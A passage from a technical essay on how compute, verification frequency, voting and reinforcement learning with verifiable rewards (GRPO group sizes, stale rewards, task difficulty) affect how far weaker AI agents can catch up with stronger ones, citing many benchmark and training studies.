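A larger token budget alone helps stronger models more than weaker ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate, and that newer models gained more than older ones. About 8% of the tasks were solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model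 completes 80% of the time. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. The same increase raised the frontier horizon from about 2 hours to 14. With twenty times the tokens, the weaker model therefore surpassed the frontier's low-budget result, but at equal budgets the gap between them grew from about one hour and twenty minutes to about ten hours.

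Matching a newer model takes far more extra tokens when the gap in capability is larger. AISI also tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the token budget tenfold improved results by at most 59%, which for GPT-4o would be one extra step. If every further tenfold increase also added one step, GPT-4o would need about eight of them, or a hundred million times the tokens, to reach Opus 4.6's score. Nobody has run that test and the trend might not hold, but no plausible speed advantage is nearly that large.

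McFadyen and colleagues' task-by-task analysis suggests a reason. Newer models did better mainly because they solved tasks that older models almost never solved, and because they solved tasks more reliably. They also used fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks analyzed, but this mattered less. More attempts can make up for low reliability, but they help little when the pass rate is almost zero.

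Long tasks also set a minimum length for an attempt. AISI estimates that the network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested completed the attack with less than 30 million tokens. An agent that split that budget into ten quick attempts would have failed every time. The research organisation Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt on MirrorCode, its benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code, and runs each task three times. One earlier run took 19 days and cost $2,600, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). An agent with a 2% pass rate needs 50 attempts on average to succeed, which would cost $130,000 at that price.

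Anyone running a weaker agent has to decide when to give up on an attempt and start another. Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The best point to stop an attempt is where this cost is lowest. On difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success fell at first as they allowed longer attempts, because very short ones almost never worked. It then rose, because the extra tokens went to runs that had already gone wrong.

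Other researchers have found a similar turning point. joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, recalls that METR's staff expected early models to level off quickly on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks. A single long run did level off, but the best score from many short runs kept rising. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rated agents against each other at different budgets, much as chess players are rated. The ratings of long-running agents rose quickly at first, but after an agent had filled and summarised its working memory a few times, its rating rose no faster than if it had made independent attempts and kept the best.

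Agents that collaborate in small teams probably do better than agents that all work independently. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested a 27-billion-parameter model with a budget of 100 agents on 12 long tasks, including formal proofs and fast GPU code. Ten separate teams of ten collaborating agents beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. For the same money, the teams also beat a frontier model on half of the tasks. Collaboration improves each attempt, and running ten teams keeps the benefit of trying several times.

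### Moving the checks inside the attempt

All the attempts described so far are scored when they are complete. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this from methods that score unfinished work and use the scores to decide where to continue. The survey treats both as ways of spending a fixed budget, but they affect a weak agent very differently.

Suppose fixing the date bug takes ten steps, every step has to be right, and success on one step is independent of the others. The weak agent gets each step right with probability 0.676, so it completes all ten with probability 0.676^10, or about 2%. The strong agent gets each step right with probability 0.912 and completes all ten about 40% of the time. The large gap between their pass rates comes from a much smaller gap on each step.

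If the only check comes at the end, each attempt takes ten steps. The weak agent needs 50 attempts on average, or 500 steps, and the strong agent needs 25 steps. If a verifier instead checks every step, and the agent can retry a failed step without losing the earlier ones, the weak agent needs 1/0.676 tries per step on average, or 14.8 tries for all ten steps. The strong agent needs 11.0.

| When the verifier checks | Weak agent | Strong agent | Break-even speed-up |
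|---|---|---|---|
| After step 10 only | 500 steps | 25 steps | 20 |
| After steps 5 and 10 | 71 steps | 16 steps | 4.5 |
| After every step | 14.8 steps | 11.0 steps | 1.35 |

A single extra check at the halfway point removes most of the weak agent's disadvantage. If evenly spaced checks divide the task into b parts, the speed-up the weak agent needs to break even is the b-th root of what it needs with only a final check. A required speed-up of 20 therefore falls to about 4.5 with two parts and 1.35 with ten.

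This result depends on generous assumptions. It assumes that the step checks never pass a bad step or reject a good one, and that they use no resources. It also assumes that the agent can save its progress and return to it exactly, and that someone has divided the task into steps a program can check before the work is finished. The library's 202 tests would not be enough to check such steps.

Slow checks change the answer considerably. If each of the ten steps takes six seconds and each check takes 300, as in the earlier example, the strong agent does best with one check at the end and needs 15 minutes on average. The weak agent does best by checking after every second step, which cuts its average time from five hours with only a final check to 57 minutes, but the break-even speed-up is now 3.8.

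The benefit of frequent checks also depends on where the weak agent goes wrong. The example spreads its errors evenly over ten steps. Suppose instead that both agents always get nine steps right and differ only on one hard step, such as working out why leap days break the function. The weak agent gets that step right 2% of the time and the strong agent 40%. With a check at every step, the weak agent needs 59 tries on average and the strong one 11.5, so the break-even speed-up is 5.1. The weak agent no longer repeats the nine easy steps, but it still needs twenty times as many tries on the hard one. Frequent checks therefore make up for careless errors across many steps much better than for a lack of insight on one hard step.

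### A million steps by voting

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided a task into the smallest possible steps. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one mistake per thousand moves, roughly the rate they saw when responses were short, would make about a thousand mistakes.

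The system used GPT-4.1-mini, which was a small, cheap model even at the time. It made a fresh call for every move and included only the current position, the previous move and the general strategy. This left out the long history of earlier moves, which tends to confuse models. The system completed all the moves without an error.

It had no verifier. For each move, the system collected answers until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

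p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, voting picks a wrong move about once in a billion steps, so the chance of finishing a million steps without error is about 99.9%. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting also lets a less accurate model replace a more accurate one. By Meyerson and colleagues' formulas, a 95% chance of a perfect solution requires the winning answer to lead by 3 votes for a model that is right 99.9% of the time, and by 8 votes for one that is right 90% of the time. The better model then needs about 3 votes per move and the worse one about 10, so if votes run one after another, the worse model breaks even when it is 3.3 times as fast. Without voting, neither model would have a realistic chance of a perfect solution. The votes for one move can also run in parallel, so the less accurate model need not take longer. Meyerson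 and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini on these grounds. They estimated that the more expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if they had made no errors.

Voting is less powerful than a verifier, however. A verifier can pick out a correct patch that appears once in fifty attempts, whereas voting on whole patches at a 2% pass rate would be hopeless. In the worst case, which the formula describes, voting needs p to be above 0.5. The weak agent in the ten-step example just meets this condition, with 0.676 per step. To finish all ten steps with 95% reliability, it would need about 226 votes in total, compared with 14.8 tries with perfect step checks. The strong agent would need about 36 votes.

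Voting also fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. Meyerson and colleagues tested for this by running 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, and no move went wrong both times. In the full run, some moves were harder than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded answers that were very long or wrongly formatted, because these tended to appear when the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

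The steps had to be small because if one call produces m moves, all m must be right for its vote to count, so the computation needed to reach agreement grows exponentially with m. Towers of Hanoi divides naturally into single moves, each of which depends only on the position and the last move. Few real tasks divide so naturally, and the researchers left open how to find such divisions. They also supplied the strategy in every prompt, to test whether a model can carry out a plan separately from whether it can think of one. Inventing the strategy would be a step quite unlike the other million, and if the model usually got it wrong, more votes would make the wrong answer more likely to win.

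## How much an agent learns from each reward

Unlike retries and votes, training changes the model, so it could eventually make the weak agent strong. How soon that happens depends on how much the training procedure can improve the agent with each score.

### One update

A common procedure for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). As Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe it in *IsoCompute Playbook*, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, a verifier scores each one 0 or 1, and the procedure compares each score with the average of the group. The result is the attempt's advantage:

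advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the weak agent makes 16 attempts at the date bug and one passes. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the passing patch has an advantage of 3.87 and each failure has −0.26. The strong agent might pass 6 of 16 attempts, which would give each success an advantage of 1.29 and each failure −0.77.

The procedure then changes the weights to raise the probability of every word fragment in the attempts with a positive advantage and lower it in the others, more strongly where the advantage is further from zero. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formula, which also removes the incentive to move a fragment's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, such as 20%. This limits how much one lucky batch can change the model.

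If all 16 attempts fail, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the agent learns nothing from the scores. Every advantage is also 0 if all 16 pass, so the agent again learns nothing from them.

| Scores in a group of 16 | Weak agent (2%) | Strong agent (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| No success | 72.4% | 0.03% |
| Exactly one success | 23.6% | 0.3% |
| At least one success and one failure | 27.6% | 99.97% |

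The weak agent therefore needs 3.6 groups on average, or 58 attempts, to get one group it can learn from. Most of the groups it can learn from contain only one successful patch, so the update depends heavily on whatever that patch included, useful or not.

A group in which every attempt fails has no effect here because the procedure subtracts the average. Under the +1 and −1 scoring that Zhu, Xia and colleagues defined, sixteen failures would make those sixteen patches less likely, but this would not help an agent with a 2% pass rate much, since most of the probability would move to other wrong patches. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (Foster and Foerster, 2025) shows that when a model never succeeds at a problem, the average update is zero under policy-gradient methods generally, including GRPO.

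### Bits per reward

Information theory limits how much anyone can learn from a pass-or-fail score. If an attempt passes with probability p, its score carries at most

−p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. The limit is 0.14 bits for the weak agent and 0.97 for the strong one. A success by the weak agent is surprising and carries 5.6 bits, but it happens once in fifty attempts, and each failure carries only 0.03 bits. By this measure alone, the weak agent would need about seven times as many attempts to receive the same amount of information, compared with twenty times as many to find a correct patch equally fast.

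Seven is probably too optimistic, because the formula gives an upper limit on information and the training procedure may use much less. GRPO, for instance, gets no learning signal from 72% of the weak agent's groups. The formula also doesn't account for what the information is about. A verifier that passed or failed patches by coin flip would produce a full bit per attempt, but an agent could learn nothing useful from it.

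Patel starts from the same formula to argue that reinforcement learning extracts little information. He calculates the information gained per unit of computing by multiplying the number of samples per unit of computing by the number of bits per sample. Reinforcement learning yields fewer samples than pretraining because an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens to earn a single score. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of existing text, so every token provides a signal.

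To illustrate the second factor, he uses the example of a model completing the phrase "The sky is". In pretraining, the model learns that the next word was "blue", which gives it −log2 p bits of information if it had assigned "blue" a probability of p. When trained with rewards, it guesses a word and learns only whether the guess was right.

| Chance of the right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Most bits from a pass-or-fail score |
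|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 2% | 5.6 | 0.14 |
| 40% | 1.3 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The last row seems to favour rewards only because it compares the surprise of one particular answer with an average over passes and failures. Anyone who sees the answer also knows whether a guess was right. The mismatch matters little at the low pass rates Patel cares about. He takes the scaling laws of pretraining to imply that each tenfold rise in the pass rate requires about the same amount of computing. If so, training a model from scratch on rewards would use nearly all the computing at pass rates where a score carries almost no information. The model's updates would also be erratic, with many batches with no successes and then a sudden jump after a rare success.

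Patel concedes that rewards carry fewer bits than pretraining but more valuable ones. Pretraining teaches a model what internet text looks like, which is only partly related to doing useful work. Rewards measure the work directly. They also apply to the model's own reasoning, including how it corrects its mistakes, and no existing text contains that reasoning. But he argues that these valuable bits are available only in a narrow range of pass rates.

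Patel's argument is strong against learning from rewards alone, but developers pretrain their agents first. Pretraining has already brought the weak agent to a pass rate of 2%, so it needs to improve twentyfold to reach 40%, rather than many thousandfold. Showing the agent the answer is also not always possible, because someone must first write a correct patch. The argument is most useful as a warning about agents that start with a very low pass rate. At 2%, more attempts can compensate for uninformative scores, but at one in 100,000, feedback could not realistically be sped up enough.

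### The length of an attempt

An agent can raise its attempt rate by giving up sooner. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyse what this does to learning. They define the relative budget of a problem as

ξ = H / E[T],

where H is the maximum number of tokens in an attempt and E[T] is the average number the base model needs to reach its first correct solution. The theory covers only problems for which that average is finite.

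When ξ is far below 1, successes are so rare that the number of attempts needed for reliable improvement grows without limit. Learning is most efficient when ξ is around 1. When ξ is far above 1, learning remains stable, but each update improves the model less because most attempts already succeed. ξ also rises as a model trains, because the model needs fewer tokens to solve the same problem.

In one version of the theory, a solution requires several insights, which arrive at random at a steady rate. If it requires ten, an attempt succeeds 54% of the time at ξ = 1 and 3% of the time at ξ = 0.5. An agent that gives up after half as many tokens can make twice as many attempts with the same number of tokens, but its total number of successes falls by a factor of more than eight.

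Wachi and colleagues tested the theory on three small models with two sets of mathematics problems. They measured the learning signal by the variance of the rewards, which was negligible below ξ = 0.8 and levelled off between about 1.5 and 1.8. They then trained two of the models with GRPO at various token limits. Accuracy after training was very low at small ξ, rose sharply near 1 and improved little beyond 1.5. The levelling off is more informative than the low accuracy at small ξ, which is weak evidence for the theory because a model that has to stop before it can finish would do badly even if the theory were wrong. The theory assumes a reward that is larger for earlier solutions, and Wachi and colleagues leave the ordinary pass-or-fail reward as an open problem.

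How often to measure within an attempt involves a different trade-off, which Zhang, Kirschner and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Managing Temporal Resolution in Continuous Value Estimation*. They studied systems that change continuously, such as robots, where an engineer wants to estimate the average cost of running a fixed controller. With a fixed number of measurements, B, and a time step h between them, the mean squared error of the estimate is approximately

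c₁h² + c₂ / (hB),

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the system. The first term is the error from missing what happens between measurements, and it shrinks as the steps get finer. The second grows as the steps get finer, because each run then uses up more measurements. The engineer can afford fewer runs, and chance differences between runs distort the average.

The best time step between measurements shrinks only with the cube root of the total number of measurements. In the simplest system analysed, 667 measurements are best divided into about 67 runs of 10 each. Using all 667 in one very finely measured run would make the mean squared error about fifty times as large. With eight times as many measurements, the best plan doubles the number per run and quadruples the number of runs. Simulations of more complicated control tasks showed the same trade-off between measurements per run and number of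 runs.

This result is about evaluating a controller, not training one, and nobody has derived it for language models. It also does not account for the fact that an agent that runs tests after each edit uses the results to choose its next edit. But the same tradeoff applies when test runs are limited. Checking one attempt in great detail leaves fewer runs for other attempts, and scores from a single attempt are poor evidence of how the agent usually performs.

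### Larger groups or more updates

A trainer with a fixed number of attempts has to choose how to divide them among problems and updates. Cheng and colleagues write the total as problems per update, times attempts per problem, times the number of updates. They compared ways of dividing it on three base models, with 8 to 2,048 attempts per problem, using about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours.

Small groups improved the model quickly at first and then levelled off, while larger groups improved it for longer. The best group size therefore rose with the total budget, up to a limit that depended on the difficulty of the problems. On problems the base model solved 30–60% of the time, the best size rose to about 512. On problems it solved at most one time in sixteen, the limit was lower, and groups of 512 gave worse final results. The date bug would be in the easier set for the strong agent and the harder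 set for the weak one.

Smaller groups work better on harder problems, even though a large group is more likely to contain a success. Cheng and colleagues explain that large groups use many attempts on problems the model never solves, which leaves fewer updates for problems it sometimes solves. The best group size also depends on the aim. On the hard set, larger groups were better for solving problems at least once in four attempts than for solving them reliably.

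A simple theory in which each problem is learned separately predicts that more updates would work better than larger groups. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, where an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. With larger groups, the improvement was more even across problems.

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for very large groups. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps and kept training it in two ways. One run kept the original 16 attempts per problem, and the other used 512 attempts per problem on a quarter as many problems per step.

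| Attempts per problem | Extra steps | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 535 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 134 | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 | 191 | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With 512 attempts, the model did better in less time and with a quarter of the steps. After about 140 hours, the average difference across more than 10,000 problems was small but statistically significant, at a third of a percentage point. Liu and colleagues tested only these two group sizes, so the best size could be between them or larger than both.

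In theory, larger groups help because they miss fewer correct answers. When training makes one correct answer more likely, it takes probability from other answers, which may include correct ones that were not sampled in the group. In a simulation with 10,000 correct answers among 128,000, training with small groups left some correct answers less likely than at the start, while training with very large groups did not.

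Part of the advantage also came from speed. Large groups used the hardware better, generating 72.4 attempts per second compared with 36.5, so the second run made 14.1 million attempts in 123 hours, while the first made 10.4 million in 134 hours. A larger share of the second run's attempts was usable, 62% compared with 41%, because fewer groups had identical scores.

On the date bug, 512 attempts by the weak agent would contain about ten successes on average, whether they formed one large group or 32 groups of 16. The large group would almost certainly have mixed scores, and about nine of the small groups would. Large groups therefore have the same success rate, but they replace several noisy updates with a single, more reliable update. This matters most when a model has stopped improving and noise can easily undo its progress.

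Earlier in training, the noisy updates from small groups can make better use of computing. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 5 and 64 attempts per problem on school mathematics and reports similar final performance for both. The larger groups needed fewer training steps, but the smaller ones needed only a fraction of the computing. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that small groups are best when computing is limited.

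### Rewards that arrive late

If the trainer keeps updating the weights without waiting for every score, the model learns partly from patches that an older version wrote. The current model might never write those patches, so their scores are less relevant to it.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, compared the two approaches by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. Each training step took 97 seconds when waiting for every attempt to finish, and 26 seconds when continuing without waiting. But within 300 steps, the model trained with waiting reached an average accuracy of 41.1% on six benchmarks, against 36.3% for the model trained without it. The gap was wider in a setting where a smaller model also ran code during its attempts, with accuracies of 45.1% with waiting and 29.2% without.

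Some of the delay builds up while the model is still writing, and the rest while finished attempts wait for the trainer. Li, Ling and colleagues shortened the queue by discarding surplus attempts that had already been scored, starting with those whose age was most likely to matter. In their experiment, this made the model learn faster, and accuracy recovered to 41.3% at 28 seconds per step.

A slow verifier makes the problem worse. If the date library's tests took five minutes and the trainer updated the model every 28 seconds, each score would arrive at least ten updates late. Slow checks would reduce both the number of scores and how much the agent learns from each one.

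Song and colleagues found that late scores also limit the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. They trained two small Llama models with ordinary GRPO and varied how many updates passed before the model generating the attempts received the new weights. Doubling this interval from 8 to 16 updates halved the largest tested learning rate that was stable. At higher rates, training often went well at first and then collapsed, and lowering the rate somewhat sometimes only delayed the collapse. A trainer that makes more updates by not waiting for scores may therefore have to make each update smaller.

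The harm from delay depends heavily on its length and on how the trainer corrects for it. *GAC* (2026) reports that, with a delay of 16 updates, existing corrections left Qwen3-8B four to five points behind training without delay, while its own method came within 0.1 points. The recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) allows a delay of eight steps and drops groups with identical scores.

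*DORA* (2026) argues that a short delay does almost no harm. Attempts that were one update old passed less often than fresh ones, 55.6% against 58.9%, but the gap disappeared when comparing problems of equal difficulty. Harder problems take longer, so their attempts are more often late. This shows that late attempts pass as often as fresh ones on equally hard problems, but not that a model learns as much from them.

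### Choosing tasks of intermediate difficulty

Trainers can also get more from each reward by choosing which tasks the agent attempts. Foster and Foerster measure the value of a task by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's pass rate. The pass rate is the chance of a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. Learnability is also the variance of the score, and it is highest at a pass rate of 50%. For the date bug, learnability is 0.0196 for the weak agent and 0.24 for the strong one. If learning per attempt were proportional to learnability, the weak agent would need about twelve times as many attempts to learn equally fast.

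In their method, the model attempts each of a large set of candidate questions several times, and much of the training then uses the questions with the highest learnability. The selection is repeated regularly because the pass rates change as the model learns. A one-billion-parameter model learned faster this way and reached higher final accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and with two training algorithms. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that filtering similarly helped GRPO, which got better results than the unfiltered version after fewer than half as many updates.

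Fewer updates do not necessarily mean less training time, because the trainer has to make attempts to find suitable tasks. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the time this takes in *SPEED-RL*. Their method makes four to eight attempts at each problem and makes more only if the scores are mixed. They reported that training was two to six times faster, but later added a notice that they were investigating an issue and that the results might change. Selection matters because a model can fail many problems on every attempt. Of 1,000 problems they tested from a common training set, a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed all 50 attempts at 34%, and one with 7 billion failed all 50 at 25.8%.

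Selection helps a weak agent less on the tasks where it is furthest behind. Eight attempts at the date bug would have mixed scores 98% of the time for the strong agent but only 15% of the time for the weak one, so the trainer would usually skip the bug for the weak agent. The weak agent would first have to practise on easier date bugs until its pass rate on this one rose. Something similar happened in Foster and Foerster's training on the MATH dataset, where the method first chose problems with short solutions and gradually moved on to problems with longer ones. Some problems may still stay out of reach however long the training lasts.

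## Whether more training on rewards extends what a model can solve

RLVR could make a model more reliable at tasks it already solves occasionally, as when the weak agent's pass rate on the date bug rises from 2% to 40%. It could also enable the model to solve tasks on which its pass rate was zero, or so low that no realistic number of attempts would have produced a success. A fast agent can do without the first improvement because it can make more attempts, but it still needs the second because more attempts don't help when the pass rate is zero.

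Comparing pass@k at small and large k helps separate the two effects. Suppose the weak agent's pass rate is 2% on 80 of 100 bugs and zero on the other 20. After a narrowing training run, its pass rate is 40% on 70 bugs and zero on the other 30. After a widening run, it is 40% on 90 bugs and zero on the other ten.

| Share of bugs solved within | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
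|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 15% | 69% | 80% |
| After the narrowing run | 28% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| After the widening run | 36% | 89% | 90% | 90% |

Judged on one attempt per bug, both training runs look like a great success. At 1,000 attempts, the untrained agent solves ten more bugs than the narrowed agent and ten fewer than the widened one. The untrained agent catches up with the narrowed one at about 103 attempts.

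### What a run of failures can show

A model that fails all n attempts may still have a pass rate above zero. If its pass rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is roughly 3/n. That value is an upper limit on p, because a model with a higher pass rate would very probably have succeeded at least once.

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible pass rate | Chance that the weak agent (2%) fails this often |
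|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 72% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 52% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2,048 | 0.15% | practically zero |

Researchers have used all four of these thresholds. With a threshold of 16 attempts, the date bug would usually count as "unsolved" for the weak agent, and a later rise to 40% would look like a new ability.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) shows how much the threshold matters in an experiment with image generators. The researchers gave a base model and its RL-trained version up to 128 tries at each of 398 prompts. The trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and the base model solved between three and five that the trained model did not, depending on how the human judges read ambiguous prompts. When the base model got 1,024 tries at those 20 prompts, it solved ten, needing several hundred images per success. The researchers found no correct image from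 the base model for the other ten, most of which asked for an unusual combination of position and colour, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

Choosing problems by one model's success also exaggerates that model's lead. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes eight problems on which a base model and an RL-trained model each failed all 16 attempts, while a modified version of the trained model solved each at least once. The modified version's accuracy on these problems fell from 9.4% to 3.6% with 256 new attempts, because some of the original successes had been lucky. The researchers declined to count the eight problems as evidence of a new ability.

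Chance also moves problems in and out of the "unsolved" group during training. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, followed a model for a few training steps on 1,024 mathematics problems. On average, 120 problems went from no correct attempts to at least one, and 116 went the other way. Counting only the newly solved problems would have suggested rapid progress, but the net gain was four.

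Short token limits cause a different kind of mislabelling, in which a fairly easy problem looks hard because the limit cuts attempts off before the model reaches its answer. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, found that training on such problems often goes well, since the model only has to compress its reasoning to fit the limit. They therefore let each attempt run to 32,000 tokens and made up to 128 attempts at a problem before calling it hard.

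### Yue and colleagues' test

The dispute over whether RLVR extends a model's abilities grew after Yue and colleagues (2025) published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, giving both the same number of attempts per problem, up to several hundred or more. With one attempt, the trained models solved clearly more problems. With more attempts, the base models caught up and in most cases overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made the models better at finding solutions the base models could already produce, and had left them unable to solve some problems the base models could solve. As in Brown and colleagues' experiment, lucky guesses may have inflated the base models' scores on mathematics,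 though probably not on programming.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after ordinary GRPO training show that the outcome of training can differ between test sets, even for a single model. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and Math-Beyond is a benchmark designed to test whether RL can help a model solve problems that its base model can't.

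| Test set and model | 1 attempt | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, base | 3.1% | 32.2% | 40.0% |
| AIME 2025, trained | 13.5% | 37.4% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2024, base | 8.6% | 58.2% | 73.3% |
| AIME 2024, trained | 28.3% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Math-Beyond, base | 4.3% | 28.7% | 39.8% |
| Math-Beyond, trained | 13.4% | 27.2% | 33.7% |

At 256 attempts, the differences on AIME are two problems in one year and one in the other, so they mean little. On Math-Beyond, the base model is ahead from 64 attempts onwards and its lead is still growing at 256, which matches the pattern Yue and colleagues described. Math-Beyond is also the test set where extending what the model can solve would have mattered most.

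The best evidence that training can remove abilities comes from *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026). The researchers gave a model 320 attempts at each of 150 problems at different points in training. At step 50 it solved 91 of them. At step 275 it solved 58 of those 91 and no new ones. The researchers then gave the later model up to 2,048 attempts at each of the 33 lost problems, and it solved none, although it solved all 33 comparison problems within 64 attempts. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation for these failures, so the model's pass rates on the lost problems had become extremely low. The model also found fewer distinct solutions to the problems it could still solve.

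*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) attributes such losses to a "winner-take-all" effect. The model learns only from its own attempts, so training mostly reinforces correct solutions that were already likely. As the model converges on a few strategies, it becomes less likely to solve problems whose correct solutions were unlikely at the start.

### Evidence that training can extend a model

Other comparisons favour the trained model at every number of attempts tested. *AuXSpec* (2026) applies Yue and colleagues' test to a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of what a program should do. Within 256 attempts, the starting model solved 85.7% of the problems and the trained model 96.3%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The trained model reached 88.2% within eight attempts, so an untrained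 agent would have to work more than 32 times as fast to match it. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

NVIDIA reports gains in pass@1 and pass@k from training 1.5-billion-parameter models for more than 3,000 steps on five kinds of task. Training discourages each model from drifting too far from a saved copy, called the reference model. NVIDIA periodically resets this copy, which lets the model move further from where it began.

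Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tracked coding problems that IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite-3.3 model had failed in all 16 initial attempts. The model's pass rate on these problems rose steadily during RL training, which Runwal and colleagues take as evidence that RL extends the set of problems a model can solve. This evidence is fairly weak, because a model with a 10% pass rate still has an 18.5% chance of failing all 16 attempts, so many of the problems may have been solvable from the start. The problems were also part of the training set. The result does show that a model can become much better at problems where its first 16 attempts gave it nothing to learn from, which is what the weak agent would need on the date bug.

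In other cases, such as Milletarì and Kundu's business agent, the gain is almost entirely in consistency. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because whether RL extends what a model can solve seems to depend much more on the task and the starting model than on RL itself. Models have usually been trained on a lot of mathematics before RL begins, so they already have many correct solutions that they could lose, and few easy ones left to learn. Formal specifications are probably less familiar, which leaves more room for improvement.

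### Most of the gains go to easier problems

An average score can rise for a long time without any progress on the hardest problems. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, grouped the 30 AIME 2025 questions by how often the base model, Olmo 3 7B, solved them before RL. The model had failed the hard questions in all 32 attempts, and its average pass rates were 3.8% on the medium questions and 22.7% on the easy ones. Its results on the easy questions improved drastically during training, but by the end it still failed most of the hard ones in all 32 attempts. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the biblical saying that those who have will be given more.

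Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, looked for the cause in what a model learned before RL. Primacy bias is a neural network's tendency to rely too heavily on its earliest training. They began with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, because they could control everything it had seen. They trained it on images in which some digits were much more common than others, then used GRPO with a reward of 1 for naming the right digit. Coverage shrank when RL started from this network, but not when it started from random weights. The more unequal the early training had been, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

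They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on either all the problems from the MATH dataset, only the easy ones or only the hard ones. They had removed the problems that a trained model still couldn't solve, so "hard" means that success was rare but possible. The table shows coverage with 128 attempts on three other sets of problems after 512 training steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
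|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training only on hard problems avoided most of the loss, but the gains over the base model were tiny. The 0.2-point gain on MATH-500 corresponds to one problem. The model also barely improved on the hard training problems.

When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only training to 2,048 steps, total coverage fell, but coverage of the problems the base model had never solved kept rising. The model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting easy ones, and on these test sets it forgot more than it learned. Some of the rise could be due to selection, since the base model would also solve a few of its "unsolved" problems given more attempts. But selection doesn't explain why this coverage kept rising with more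 training, or why training on all the problems produced a much smaller rise.

This explains quite well why the same method can seem to extend a model in one study and narrow it in another. A model that fails nearly every problem in a test before training has few successes to lose, so new successes dominate the result. If the model already does well, losses on easy problems can hide progress on hard ones.

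### Why training stalls, and what more attempts can do

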